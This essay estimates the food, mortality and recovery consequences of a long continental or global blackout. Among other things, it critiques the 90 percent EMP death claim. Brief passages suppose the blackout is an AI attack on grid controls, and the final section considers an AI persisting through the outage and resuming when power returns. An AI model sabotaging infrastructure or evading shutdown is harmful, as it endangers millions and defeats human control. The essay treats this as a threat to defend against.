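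Blouin and colleagues tested their model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and concluded that it had predictive validity. But Venezuelans were already going hungry for other reasons. Rodríguez (2022), in *The economic determinants of Venezuela's hunger crisis*, attributes the hunger to a fall of more than 90% in oil revenue, which forced the country to cut imports of food and farm supplies. In March 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) found a market stall in Caracas piled with fruit and vegetables, but the seller expected less food within four months because farmers in his home state had no seeds. Analysts told the paper that the government had not imported seeds, fertiliser or pesticides for that year's crop.

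It is therefore hard to tell how much of Venezuela's food shortage the blackouts caused, and a model could match the total shortage for the wrong reasons. The main blackout also lasted only about a week, so a match would give some support to the model's forecast for an outage of weeks, but much less to its forecast for a year.

### The next harvest

Modern farms use diesel for their machines, pumps for irrigation, and fertiliser and pesticides from factories that need power. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to harvests if farms worldwide lost these inputs, a scenario that researchers call global catastrophic infrastructure loss. The study covered wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 percent of the calories in the human diet.

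The researchers divided the world's farmland into grid cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator. They then fitted a statistical model of how yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil:

ln(Y) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Y is the expected yield, each x is one of these factors, and each β is the strength of that factor's effect. Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation and losing fertiliser each cut a crop by 40 percent, losing both leaves 36 percent of it (0.6 × 0.6).

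In the first year, farms in the model have fuel for their machines but no powered irrigation. They share out leftover stocks of fertiliser and pesticides, which amount to roughly a tenth of normal use. People slaughter most livestock, so there is also less manure. From the second year, farms have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides. The only nitrogen they add comes from the manure of working cattle, with one animal for every 5 hectares. This provides about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while intensive farms commonly apply more than 100.

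| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air, but yields fall once the machines stop. Losses are heaviest where farming is most industrial, reaching 75 percent in parts of Central Europe. Most African countries lose less, though their yields are lower to begin with.

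The fuel assumption looks optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world has 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent of diesel above ground, and that farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. At that rate, farms would need about three-quarters of the diesel in a year, leaving the rest for all lorries, ships and emergency generators. Officials would also have to get the fuel to millions of farms before sowing and harvest, through the same distribution system that hospitals depend on.

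The true losses could also be greater than the model estimates for other reasons. The researchers left out improved crop varieties because they lacked adequate data, and they note that this probably understates the losses. Much of the world's corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy new each year, because saved seed yields less. The model also compares places that farm differently today, but farmers who suddenly lost their tractors would lack the tools and skills of those who have always worked without them.

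The fit is weakest for low yields, which matter most after a collapse. In the model, rice yields even rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which suggests that some of its effects are only correlations. The broad result, that yields would fall by a third to a half rather than to almost nothing, is more reliable than the figure for any one crop.

A blackout of a few months would do less harm than either phase of the model, though the harm would depend heavily on its timing. One that ended in midwinter might barely affect the next summer's crops, but one in early spring could stop deliveries of seed and fertiliser when farmers needed them.

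### Feeding everyone without industry

The world could still grow enough food if it lost industry indefinitely, according to Cole and colleagues. They assumed that yields would fall to preindustrial levels, about 60 percent below today's average. Total food production would then fall from about 3.8 billion tonnes of dry matter a year to 1.5 billion. If people halved waste and ate the crops that now go to animals and biofuels, the supply would still be 115 percent of what humanity needs.

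Cattle would replace tractors. The world has about one head of cattle for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, while a preindustrial farm typically needed one for every 7.4 hectares. To fertilise the soil, farmers could plant more beans and peas, which add nitrogen, and use human waste and ash from wood dug out of landfills.

The food would be very unevenly spread. The table lists the estimates by continent next to the yield losses in the model by Moersdorf and colleagues.

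| Continent | Months of stored food (Cole) | Kilocalories per person per day without industry (Cole) | Yield loss, first year and later (Moersdorf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 9.7 | 5,500 | 30%, then 48% |
| South America | 5.0 | 3,300 | 25%, then 44% |
| Europe | 6.9 | 1,300 | 25%, then 44% |
| Asia | 3.4 | 2,200 | About 32% over both periods |
| Oceania | 13.2 | 7,400 | 30%, then 48% |
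| Africa | 1.7 | 1,800 | About 26% over both periods |

Cole and colleagues proposed closing the gap by moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, in wind-powered ships that would carry grain on the return trip. They left economics and politics for later work, a large omission in a plan to resettle 440 million people without electricity.

Europe might not need the move. The low European figure comes from assuming that yields there would fall to a seventh of today's, because European wheat now yields about seven times as much as it did before industrialization. With the later model's 44 percent loss, the same method gives Europe about 5,100 kilocalories per person. Even a 75 percent loss across the continent would leave about 2,300. The later estimate is more convincing on this point because it uses data on each farming region.

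Africa's position is more worrying, because its stores would last less than two months and its farms have little surplus to redirect. In much of the world, people would also have to learn to farm by hand, train cattle that have never pulled a plough, and make the ploughs before the stored food ran out. The 115 percent is what farms could produce once that change was complete, and many people could starve before then.

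### A calorie budget for the United States

Richards calculated that American food stocks would last 21 to 26 months if a disaster in September, just before the main harvest, stopped all farming but left industry working. That assumes 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, a cut in consumer waste from 33 to 13 percent, and no edible crops for livestock or biofuel. The 26-month figure includes extra fishing and sugar made from wood in converted ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills. Those facilities would be of little use without power.

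A long blackout is almost the opposite disaster, since crops would still grow but industry would not work. The budget below adapts the estimate to a blackout that begins in early September. For illustration, it assumes that 30 percent of stored crops spoil or stay out of reach, that people save little chilled food and about half as much meat from slaughtered livestock as in the original estimate, and that farmers bring in half the autumn harvest.

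| Source of food | Days of food if farming stops but industry works (Richards) | Days of food in a long blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Stored crops | 617 | 430 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 24 | 5 |
| Livestock | 44 | 20 |
| Autumn harvest | 0 | 730 |
| Total | 685 | 1,185 |

The harvest figure comes from the change in food stocks over the autumn. In December, American stocks could feed the country for almost 70 months, about 48 months longer than in September. Those 48 months are roughly 1,460 days of food, and half of that is 730 days.

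On paper, then, the country could get through a year without power even with no harvest, because its other food sources would last 455 days. Later harvests would be smaller. If yields were 30 percent below normal in the next growing season and 48 percent below normal in the one after, and farmers still gathered half of each crop, they would bring in about 510 days of food in the first season and 380 in the second. The second harvest would barely last a year, and the country would have to draw on its stores if farmers gathered less than 48 percent of that crop.

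It is uncertain whether farmers could gather half the crop without fuel. The United States harvests roughly 120 million hectares. At one animal for every 5 hectares, that would require 24 million working cattle. The country has about 92 million cattle, but almost none have been trained to work. Keeping tractors and combine harvesters supplied with diesel would therefore do more for the food supply than any plan for farming by hand.

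Twenty long freight trains could carry a day's grain for 340 million people, about 204,000 tonnes at 600 grams each, so transport is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Diesel locomotives can run without the grid, although signals and track switches need some power.

The government would also have to stop farmers from feeding grain to livestock. American farmers feed their animals roughly 150 million tonnes of corn a year, or about 400,000 tonnes a day, which is enough to feed the whole population for about two days. Waiting a month to act would therefore use up about 60 days of food, but acting sooner would mean ordering farmers to slaughter healthy herds when the power might return the following week.

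### Countries that import their food

The United States is probably among the countries best able to survive such a disaster, which is why Richards chose it. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that Denkenberger helped to found, points out that many other countries rely on imports.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the crop model's later yield losses to world trade in the same four crops. Most countries lost between 25 and 50 percent of their imports. Trading relationships changed little overall, but a few countries, including Britain, Ireland and Iran, had to find almost entirely new partners for wheat. Denkenberger is an author of this study, the crop model, the American food model and the 2016 estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent studies.

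The trade model assumes that if a country's yields fall by 30 percent, its exports also fall by 30 percent. A government with hungry citizens might cut exports further. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, uses 70 million and exports 30 million. If its harvest fell to 70 million tonnes, the model would have it export 21 million and keep 49 million. The country could instead use as much wheat as before and export none.

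## How many people would die

In a blackout that lasts days, most of the extra deaths come from heat or cold, accidents and interrupted medical care. In one that lasted a year, hunger and infection could kill far more. For the United States, plausible assumptions about a year without normal grid power produce estimates from about 2 million to nearly 120 million deaths, depending mainly on how much food reaches people. A better-known claim, that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year, comes from remarks in Congress about a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and is based on a comparison with the 19th century.

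### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

At a hearing in June 1999, Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, asked the physicist Lowell Wood what would happen if the grid took a year to rebuild after a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. According to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Wood said, in what he called a "loose, informal characterization", that the pulse would set the country back about a century and the population would shrink to the number that the older economy could support. When Bartlett pointed out that the country had changed a great deal since then, Wood answered "Within a factor of ten" and said tens of millions of Americans would be left. Another witness, Gordon Soper, said experts were still arguing fiercely about whether a pulse would shut down the grid at all.

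Wood later joined the EMP Commission, which testified in July 2004. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S* (2005), Bartlett suggested at that hearing that the population might shrink by "a good two-thirds". Without accepting or rejecting the number, Wood replied that the population in the late 19th century had been almost ten times smaller, and that farmers no longer had the horses and mules that used to pull their equipment. Without electricity and diesel, he said, Americans would miss the harvest and starve the following winter.

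The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005) records Wood as saying in March 2005 that an electromagnetic pulse could cause anything from an ordinary blackout, with essentially no loss of life, to a disaster that might kill 90 percent of the population. He warned that such estimates involved two large extrapolations, from nuclear tests in the 1960s to equipment in a laboratory, and from the laboratory to a whole country.

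He separately gave the Commission's own estimate that tens of millions would die, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for more than a year. Taken literally, tens of millions was between about 7 percent and a third of the population at the time. Wood then added that most Americans would die, which is well above that range.

In July 2008 Bartlett asked William Graham, the Commission's chairman, whether *One Second After*, a novel Bartlett had read before publication, was realistic. In it, a HEMP leads to the deaths of 90 percent of Americans within a year and leaves only 25,000 people alive in New York City. "We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He said there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but that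 a rural economy could probably support about 30 million. The figure predates the novel, since Wood had talked about a factor of ten nine years earlier. But Graham endorsed a number that Bartlett had taken from fiction, and his only calculation was the comparison with a rural past.

James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, turned these remarks into two estimates. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, he told a Senate committee in July 2015 that either two-thirds or 90 percent of Americans would die within a year or so. He attributed both figures to the Commission's 2008 report. His written testimony, *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe* (Woolsey, 2015), called an electromagnetic pulse a threat to the survival of the American people and presented this as the expert consensus.

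*An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, the 2019 review, found no published model behind the 90 percent figure and could not trace it to a primary source. The passage it quotes from the Commission's 2008 report warns that many people would die but gives no number. The review wrongly states that the Commission's chairman gave no estimate of deaths. He gave none at the 2004 hearing it cites, but he did give one in an answer in 2008.

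Graham, Woolsey and Peter Pry, the Commission's former chief of staff, defended the claim later that year in *Millions of Americans Could Die* (The National Interest, 2019). Their evidence was the testimony itself and the size of the American population in 1882 and 1922. They quoted Wood's 90 percent figure but left out the low end of his range.

### Testing the comparison with the past

The argument assumes that a country without electricity can feed only as many people as it did before it had electricity. The share who die is then

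1 − (old population / present population)

The answer depends on which year one picks. The table uses a present population of 300 million, as Graham did.

| Year | US population | Implied share who die |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 90% |
| 1880 | 50 million | 83% |
| 1900 | 76 million | 75% |
| 1920 | 106 million | 65% |

Wood's population drop of "almost a factor of 10" is too large to match the late 19th century, when the US population was between a sixth and a quarter of its 2004 level. Graham's figure of 30 million matches the population on the eve of the Civil War. A loss of two-thirds would leave roughly the population of 1920, when many American cities already had electricity.

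A bigger problem is that each of these populations was smaller than the land could have fed. In 1900 the United States exported a lot of grain, and its farms also fed more than 20 million horses and mules. According to the 2019 review, farmers now cultivate only 6 percent more land than in 1900, so most of the growth in output since then has come from higher yields. The crop model of Moersdorf and colleagues suggests that yields would fall only partway back to their 1900 level.

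Wood's point about horses and mules is a partial answer to this objection. Nearly 40 percent of Americans lived on farms in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent now, and people who lost their machines overnight would lack the animals and skills of their great-grandparents. If industry never came back, the country might for a time support fewer people than it did in 1900, though over a single year stored food matters more than farming skill.

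The 90 percent claim also needs nearly everything else to fail for the whole year:

- **Restoration.** Wood told the Senate Judiciary Committee that recovery could take decades because hundreds of transformers would burn out and no American factory made large ones. Most estimates of transformer losses are now lower, and the country does have some factories that make power transformers. At the same hearing Peter Fonash, of the Department of Homeland Security, expected serious disruption to telephone networks but a rapid recovery.
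- **Machines.** Graham agreed in 2008 with Bartlett's picture of a country where almost nobody could drive. But the physicist Richard Garwin told a hearing in 2015, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Senate, that only 3 of the 37 petrol cars in the Commission's tests had stopped running, and that all three restarted. Getting fuel would be harder than finding a working engine.
- **Outside help.** This is the claim's most reasonable assumption. Pry told the Senate in 2005 that places hit by a hurricane recover because help arrives from beyond the edge of the damage. A continental blackout would leave no such edge on land, though ships could still bring food if other continents had power.
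- **Rationing.** The comparison with the past leaves no room for sharing out stored food or for feeding people the grain meant for livestock.

The last assumption is extreme given how much food the United States stores. The country has about 455 days of usable stored food, according to the calorie budget adapted from Richards. If 90 percent of the population died, the survivors would eat in a year what the whole population eats in 37 days. If everyone else ate for a month before dying, that would add 27 days. About 85 percent of the usable food would still be uneaten. That could happen only if distribution almost completely failed, or if disease, thirst or violence killed most people before they starved.

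The siege of Leningrad in the Second World War was in some ways worse than a blackout, because an army was trying to starve the city. Leningrad had about 2.5 million people when the German army cut it off in September 1941. In the first winter it lost most of its electricity, heating and running water, and many residents received 125 grams of bread a day. Estimates of civilian deaths range from about 630,000 to a million, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the population. But Leningrad also had a government that rationed food and a supply route across a frozen lake, which a collapsed country might lack.

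### Deaths in real blackouts

Doctors rarely record a power cut on a death certificate, so researchers estimate excess deaths by comparing the number of people who died with the number normally expected for that place and season. The estimate depends heavily on how they calculate the expected number.

| Blackout | Deaths that officials or reporters linked to the event | Statistical estimate of extra deaths | Extra deaths per million people |
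|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | A handful | About 90 | 11 |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 64 at first | 1,139 to 4,645; the government adopted 2,975 | About 900, using 2,975 |
| Texas, February 2021 | 246 | About 700 | 24 |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | At least 8 | Hard to separate from chance if small | Not comparable |

*Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths during the New York blackout with the number expected from a statistical model of many years of daily deaths, adjusted for season and weather. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent, other deaths by 25 percent, and total deaths by 28 percent. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of the month, so the victims were not just people who would have died a few days later anyway. But this was one blackout in one city, and the uncertainty around each percentage is wide.

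Puerto Rico is the closest modern example of a long blackout in a place with American hospitals and habits. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid on 20 September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households, which by the end of 2017 had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without running water. It estimated 4,645 extra deaths by then, but the estimate rested on only 38 reported deaths, so the true figure could have been anywhere from about 800 to 8,500.

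Santos-Lozada and Howard used death records instead and found 1,139 extra deaths by December 2017. They compared monthly totals with those of earlier years, which misses part of the increase if many people have left. Researchers at George Washington University accounted for the island's population falling by about 8 percent and followed deaths until February 2018, which gave the figure of 2,975. That estimate is probably the best of the three, although it cannot separate the effects of losing power from those of flooding, blocked roads and damaged homes.

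Deaths in Texas are also hard to attribute to the blackout, because the cold would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on. The state counted deaths that it could link individually to the storm. BuzzFeed News instead estimated about 700 deaths from the excess in total deaths, with a range from 426 to 978. Covid-19 was also killing many Texans that winter, which makes the normal number of deaths harder to establish. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost power at the peak. If all 700 deaths were among the roughly 10 million people affected, the rate would be about 70 per million.

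Reporters linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout of April 2025, which was short and happened in mild weather. Spain normally has about 1,150 deaths a day, and that total often varies by 70 in either direction by chance, so a smaller one-day rise could easily go unnoticed.

### Who dies and why

People who depend on powered medical equipment are at risk first. Roughly 3 million Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, use such equipment at home. A portable ventilator's battery lasts only hours, and many oxygen machines have no battery. A woman who relied on an oxygen machine was among those who died during Spain's 2025 blackout.

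Cold caused 161 of the 246 deaths in the Texas count. Another 25 came from existing illnesses that got worse, 22 from road accidents, 19 from carbon monoxide, 10 from fires and 9 from falls. Carbon monoxide poisoning usually happens when people run a generator, a grill or a car in an enclosed space. A home generator killed three members of one family in Galicia during the 2025 blackout.

Heat can be deadlier than cold where people depend on air conditioning. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone et al., 2023) models a blackout of several days during a severe heat wave and estimates roughly 13,000 deaths in Phoenix, close to 1 percent of the city's population, and far fewer in Atlanta and Detroit. No recorded blackout has come near the death rate estimated for Phoenix, and the simulation may underestimate how many people would drive somewhere cooler.

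Missed treatment becomes a more important cause of death as an outage continues. In the Puerto Rican survey, households blamed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane on delayed or interrupted care. Some people could not get medicine or reach a doctor, and others could not run medical equipment at home. Dialysis patients can die within one or two weeks if treatment stops, because potassium and fluid build up. People with type 1 diabetes usually die within days or weeks without insulin.

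The extra deaths also fall unevenly. In Puerto Rico, the risk of death stayed high until at least February 2018 for men over 65 and people in the poorest municipalities.

### Why the two kinds of evidence don't meet

If New York's 28 percent increase in deaths applied to the whole United States for a year, about 870,000 more people would die, or a quarter of 1 percent of the population. That estimate leaves out starvation, which takes longer than the two-day blackout, and most of the infections that follow when water and sewage systems fail. Even Puerto Rico's outage provides little evidence about hunger, because the mainland sent food, water, fuel and generators, and many islanders moved there.

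The 90 percent claim has the opposite fault. Its figure for deaths within a year is based on the population that would eventually remain in a society that had lost all its technology. It doesn't account for people moving grain, repairing pumps or leaving cities.

The western Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45 falls between the two. The German occupiers restricted food transport, and the region ran out of coal, gas and most of its electricity. Official rations fell below 1,000 kilocalories a day. About 20,000 of the region's roughly 4.5 million people died, or 0.4 percent. Many others survived on food from the countryside and soup kitchens, and relief arrived in the spring.

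### One week, three months and one year

A rough estimate for the United States can combine these cases:

D = (b × k × t) + C + (h × N)

- D is the number of extra deaths.
- b is the normal number of deaths, about 8,500 a day.
- k is the general rise in deaths from heat, cold, accidents and poorer care.
- t is the length of the blackout in days.
- C is the number of deaths from losing dialysis and insulin. About 550,000 Americans need dialysis, and about 2 million have type 1 diabetes.
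- h is the share of the population that dies of hunger and infection.
- N is the population, 340 million.

The low estimates assume that the authorities keep some power and fuel flowing to hospitals and waterworks and distribute stored food, while the high estimates assume that the authorities largely fail to do so.

| Time without normal power | k | C | h | Extra deaths | Input that matters most |
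|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, low | 28% | 0 | 0 | 17,000 (0.005%) | General rise in deaths |
| One week, high | 50% | 55,000 | 0 | 85,000 (0.025%) | Access to dialysis |
| Three months, low | 28% | 55,000 | 0 | 270,000 (0.08%) | General rise in deaths |
| Three months, high | 100% | 1.4 million | 2% | 9 million (2.6%) | Hunger and infection |
| One year, low | 28% | 180,000 | 0.4% | 2.4 million (0.7%) | Hunger and infection |
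| One year, high | 100% | 2.1 million | 33% | 117 million (35%) | Hunger and infection |

The 28 percent comes from New York, the 0.4 percent from the Netherlands and the 33 percent from Leningrad. The other inputs are judgements. The high case for one week assumes that a tenth of dialysis patients die. For three months, it assumes that 80 percent of them die, along with half of people with type 1 diabetes. For a year, it assumes that all dialysis patients and three-quarters of people with type 1 diabetes die.

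The low three-month estimate is close to the 0.09 percent of Puerto Rico's population that died after Hurricane Maria, which gives it some support. The one-week estimates depend on the season and on medical care. A severe heat wave across the Southwest could add tens of thousands of deaths if the Phoenix simulation is right.

For longer outages, nearly all the uncertainty is in h. Each percentage point added to h adds 3.4 million deaths. In the high case for a year-long outage, doubling the general rise in deaths would add only 3.1 million to a total of 117 million. Better data on past blackouts would do little to narrow the range for a year without power, because they provide almost no information about hunger.

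The Commission's "tens of millions" falls within the one-year range, while the figures of two-thirds and 90 percent are well above it. Deaths could exceed the high case, but for two-thirds of Americans to die, hunger and infection would have to kill about twice the share of people they killed in Leningrad, even though the United States has over a year of food in store.

An AI attack that disabled control systems but left the transformers intact would probably cause a death toll closer to the one-week estimates if crews could restore most of the power by hand within about two weeks. If they could not, the three-month estimates would be a better guide, and the death toll would depend increasingly on food and clean water.

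## Recovery when the damage is continental or worldwide

Places that recovered from long outages had help from outside. The mainland sent Puerto Rico food, fuel and generators, and Ukraine got transformers from countries whose factories still had power. A blackout across one continent would spread that help over many more people, and a worldwide one would remove it, so how far a blackout spreads matters as much as how long it lasts.

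### One continent or all of them

Suppose the world had six power grids of equal size, and each would need 12 months to rebuild its control systems with its own crews. If every working grid lent a tenth of its crews to the others, the time in months would be

T = 12 / (1 + 0.1 × (6 − m) / m)

where m is the number of grids that have failed. With one grid down, the work would take 8 months. With three down it would take almost 11, and with all six down it would take the full 12. The real gap would be wider, because the example assumes that spare parts keep arriving. If every grid fails, so do the factories that make controllers and transformers.

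If only one continent were damaged, it could also get food from the others. North America has about 600 million people. A daily ration of 600 grams of grain each would take 360,000 tonnes a day, or six large bulk carriers, and a year of this would use less than 5 percent of the world's normal grain harvest. Getting the grain ashore would be harder. At a 2018 workshop on losing a region's electricity, Denkenberger noted that many port cranes run on electricity, so outsiders might have to send diesel cranes, along with vehicles, fuel and generators. Participants suggested using nuclear-powered ships as floating power stations, but weren't sure the transformers on shore could connect them to the local grid.

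Other countries might not help. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues say in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) that it is uncertain whether other countries would help, do nothing or conquer the affected ones. One workshop group thought nobody would invade the United States if only the east lost power, because the western states and the navy would still be working. After an AI attack, other governments would have another reason to limit contact, because the same software might reach their own grids. They could still ship grain, but they might cut their data links and forbid their engineers to plug anything in.

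A worldwide blackout would not have to stay worldwide, because the first large region to restart could send crews and parts to the next.

### Guesses about the long-term damage

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much losing nearly all of the world's industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value of everything people might achieve over thousands or millions of years. A 10 percent reduction could mean a one-in-ten chance that civilization never recovers, or a future certain to be a tenth worse than it might have been.

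Participants at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, estimated the reduction at 16 percent on average. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, estimated it at 7 percent. Both figures assume no preparation beyond what existed at the time.

The researchers think that a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They worry more about what might follow. Cities could empty and people could stop cooperating beyond their clans, and an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might then kill a population that had never rebuilt. Or society could recover under a worldwide dictatorship, or with worse values than before.

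The conference poll is very weak evidence. The audience had heard a presentation on the subject in the same session, and people who attend such conferences are more likely than most to take these risks seriously. They chose from four ranges, and the researchers turned each range into a single number. About half the audience chose "10% to 100%", which the researchers recorded as 30 percent. Those answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points in the mean. The mean would have been about 6 percent if everyone in that half had meant 10 percent, and about 28 percent if they had all meant 55 percent, the middle of the range.

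The paper also considers the loss of a tenth of the world's industry, which is roughly what a blackout on one continent might cause. Sandberg estimated that this would reduce humanity's potential by 0.4 percent, about a seventeenth of his figure for a worldwide loss. The paper's other model used 13 percent, almost as high as its worldwide figure. But that number came from a survey about a 10 percent fall in food production, not industry. Sandberg's larger gap between the two losses is easier to believe, because nine-tenths of the world's industry would still be there to help.

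### Whether survivors could rebuild

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the collapse of civilization, concluded that a disaster would have to reduce the world's population to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 before extinction became more likely than not. Even if a year-long blackout killed 90 percent of Americans, as some witnesses told Congress it might, about 34 million people would be left in the United States alone.

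Part of her argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 groups would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This holds only if the groups' fates are independent, so that a drought or an epidemic that kills one group leaves the others unharmed.

Survivors would also have leftover goods to live on while they learned to farm, and between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. But Rodriguez describes well-equipped European expeditions that starved where local people were thriving, because the explorers did not know how to find food there.

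Surviving is easier than rebuilding an industrial society. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about both. According to a summary of his argument by the video channel A Happier World, if 99 percent of humanity died, the remaining 80 million would be as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have modern tools, buildings and knowledge. The video also gives examples of past recoveries. Hiroshima had some trains and water pumps running within days of the atomic bomb, and its population recovered within a decade. Rome declined in the fifth century and didn't pass its earlier population peak until the 1930s.

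Hiroshima is a poor guide to recovery from a worldwide collapse because the rest of the country could still send help. Rome is a closer comparison for the loss of institutions, because the state that had fed and supplied the city was gone.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that isolated peoples have founded civilizations at least seven times, and that the ruins of ours would make it easier to build another. Melting down old railings, for instance, takes less skill than smelting iron from ore.

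In a draft from 2019–20, Rodriguez tried to estimate how long rebuilding would take if survivors went back to hunting and gathering. She started with 10,000 years, roughly the time from the first farms to the first factories, then judged how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, allowing for depleted fuels | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
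| Knowledge from books and surviving objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors gives a recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the original, taking 100 to 3,700 years. If the first industrial revolution happened by luck, she thinks the range could be 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the speedup comes from surviving institutions, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the first range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

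Rodriguez put the chance of an eventual recovery at between 97 and 99.99 percent. That range assumes that only a natural disaster could wipe people out first, and that the chance of this is 1 in 870,000 a year. Ord and two colleagues calculated that figure as an upper limit, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. Their higher limit of 1 in 14,000, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, lowers her range to between 32 and 99 percent. When she published the draft two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She had also become less optimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for millennia.

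One of the main disputes is whether survivors would have enough fuel to industrialise again. Britain industrialised with easily reached coal, and MacAskill worries that little such coal will remain. Rodriguez replies that a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal and use water power. A blackout would leave the coal in place, but many of the giant machines that dig it run on electricity.

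Knowledge can also disappear while examples of it survive. Builders lost the Roman method of making concrete for well over a thousand years, even though they could study the Pantheon. Rodriguez replies that the world now has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to fight a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate, but they are a poor substitute for practice in skills such as surgery. Small populations also tend to lose skills, because fewer pupils surpass their teachers.

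Concerns about conflict and lost institutions are harder to answer. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a collapse in which governments fall, fighting spreads and people stop planning ahead. Rodriguez expects violence over supplies at first, but doubts it would be equally bad everywhere. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction and permanent collapse are unlikely but impossible to rule out. In a comment on the MacAskill video, he says the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

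Most of this debate concerns disasters far worse than a long blackout. A blackout would leave most machines in place and, unless the most pessimistic claims are right, most of the people who know how to use them. Rodriguez thinks recovery would be much harder if it took longer than a lifetime, because nobody would remember how the old systems worked. Her estimates of recovery taking centuries would therefore be relevant to a blackout only if the power stayed off for decades.

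### Which places would cope best

The 2026 review by Jehn and colleagues used 152 documents to assess which countries could best withstand several kinds of global catastrophe. Effective government, low inequality and public trust helped in all of them. According to the review, countries would also cope better with a loss of electricity and industry if their farms needed little fertiliser, their forests could supply fuel, and their grids could split into independent sections, restart without outside power and be run by hand.

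Australia and New Zealand do best, provided they can keep trading. Both are stable democracies that produce a lot of food, and New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, but they would struggle without imported fuel and medicine. The reviewers also pick out Switzerland and Uruguay, which are democratic, relatively equal and well supplied with hydropower. They mention Cuba too, because it has coped with shortages of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

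The traits that help a country avoid a collapse often make one harder to survive. A rich industrial country can pay for strong cyber defences and make its own spare parts, but it relies on digital systems for nearly everything. A region of small farms loses less when those systems fail, but its lower yields leave it with less spare food. Similarly, a remote island can close its borders in a pandemic but is far from help in a blackout.

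A country can have some of both if it pays for it. The review suggests hardwired controls, which nobody can alter remotely, and grids that crews can switch to manual operation. That would mean buying equipment that goes unused in a normal year and giving staff regular practice at running the grid manually.

The choice of countries is only a rough guide. The reviewers counted how often the literature described each one as resilient, and much of that literature comes from a small group of researchers who study Australia and New Zealand. The reviewers inferred that Switzerland and Uruguay belonged on the list. Few of the documents discuss large cyberattacks. Distance protects less against those than against a nuclear explosion, because an attacker can reach New Zealand through a cable as easily as a country next door. However, an island with only a few undersea cables could disconnect from the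 internet faster than a country in the middle of Europe.

### An AI that stops when the power does

Unlike a solar storm, an AI that caused a blackout could still be active when repairs began, if it could keep its computers running.

If the AI couldn't keep its data centres powered, it would stop when their last generator ran out of fuel. Its files would stay on the drives, though, and could run again once power returned. Engineers would therefore have to check or erase the grid's control computers before switching them on. They could supply hospitals, waterworks and homes first and leave data centres disconnected. The work would be like rebuilding control systems after an ordinary cyberattack, but at far more sites and without outside help.

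Distrust would slow recovery further. Operators can usually trust a normal reading after a storm, but after an AI attack it might be false, and so might a telephone call in a colleague's voice. Banks, ports and neighbouring grid operators would each want proof that the others' systems were uncompromised before reconnecting to them. If countries accepted different kinds of proof, trade could stay low long after the power was back.

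Rodriguez doubts that people would permanently give up technology after it caused a disaster, because every group of survivors would have to agree and then resist its obvious benefits for centuries. This is a good argument about the distant future, but it is less reassuring about the first year, when many people could die if survivors hesitated for a few months to reconnect a fuel depot.

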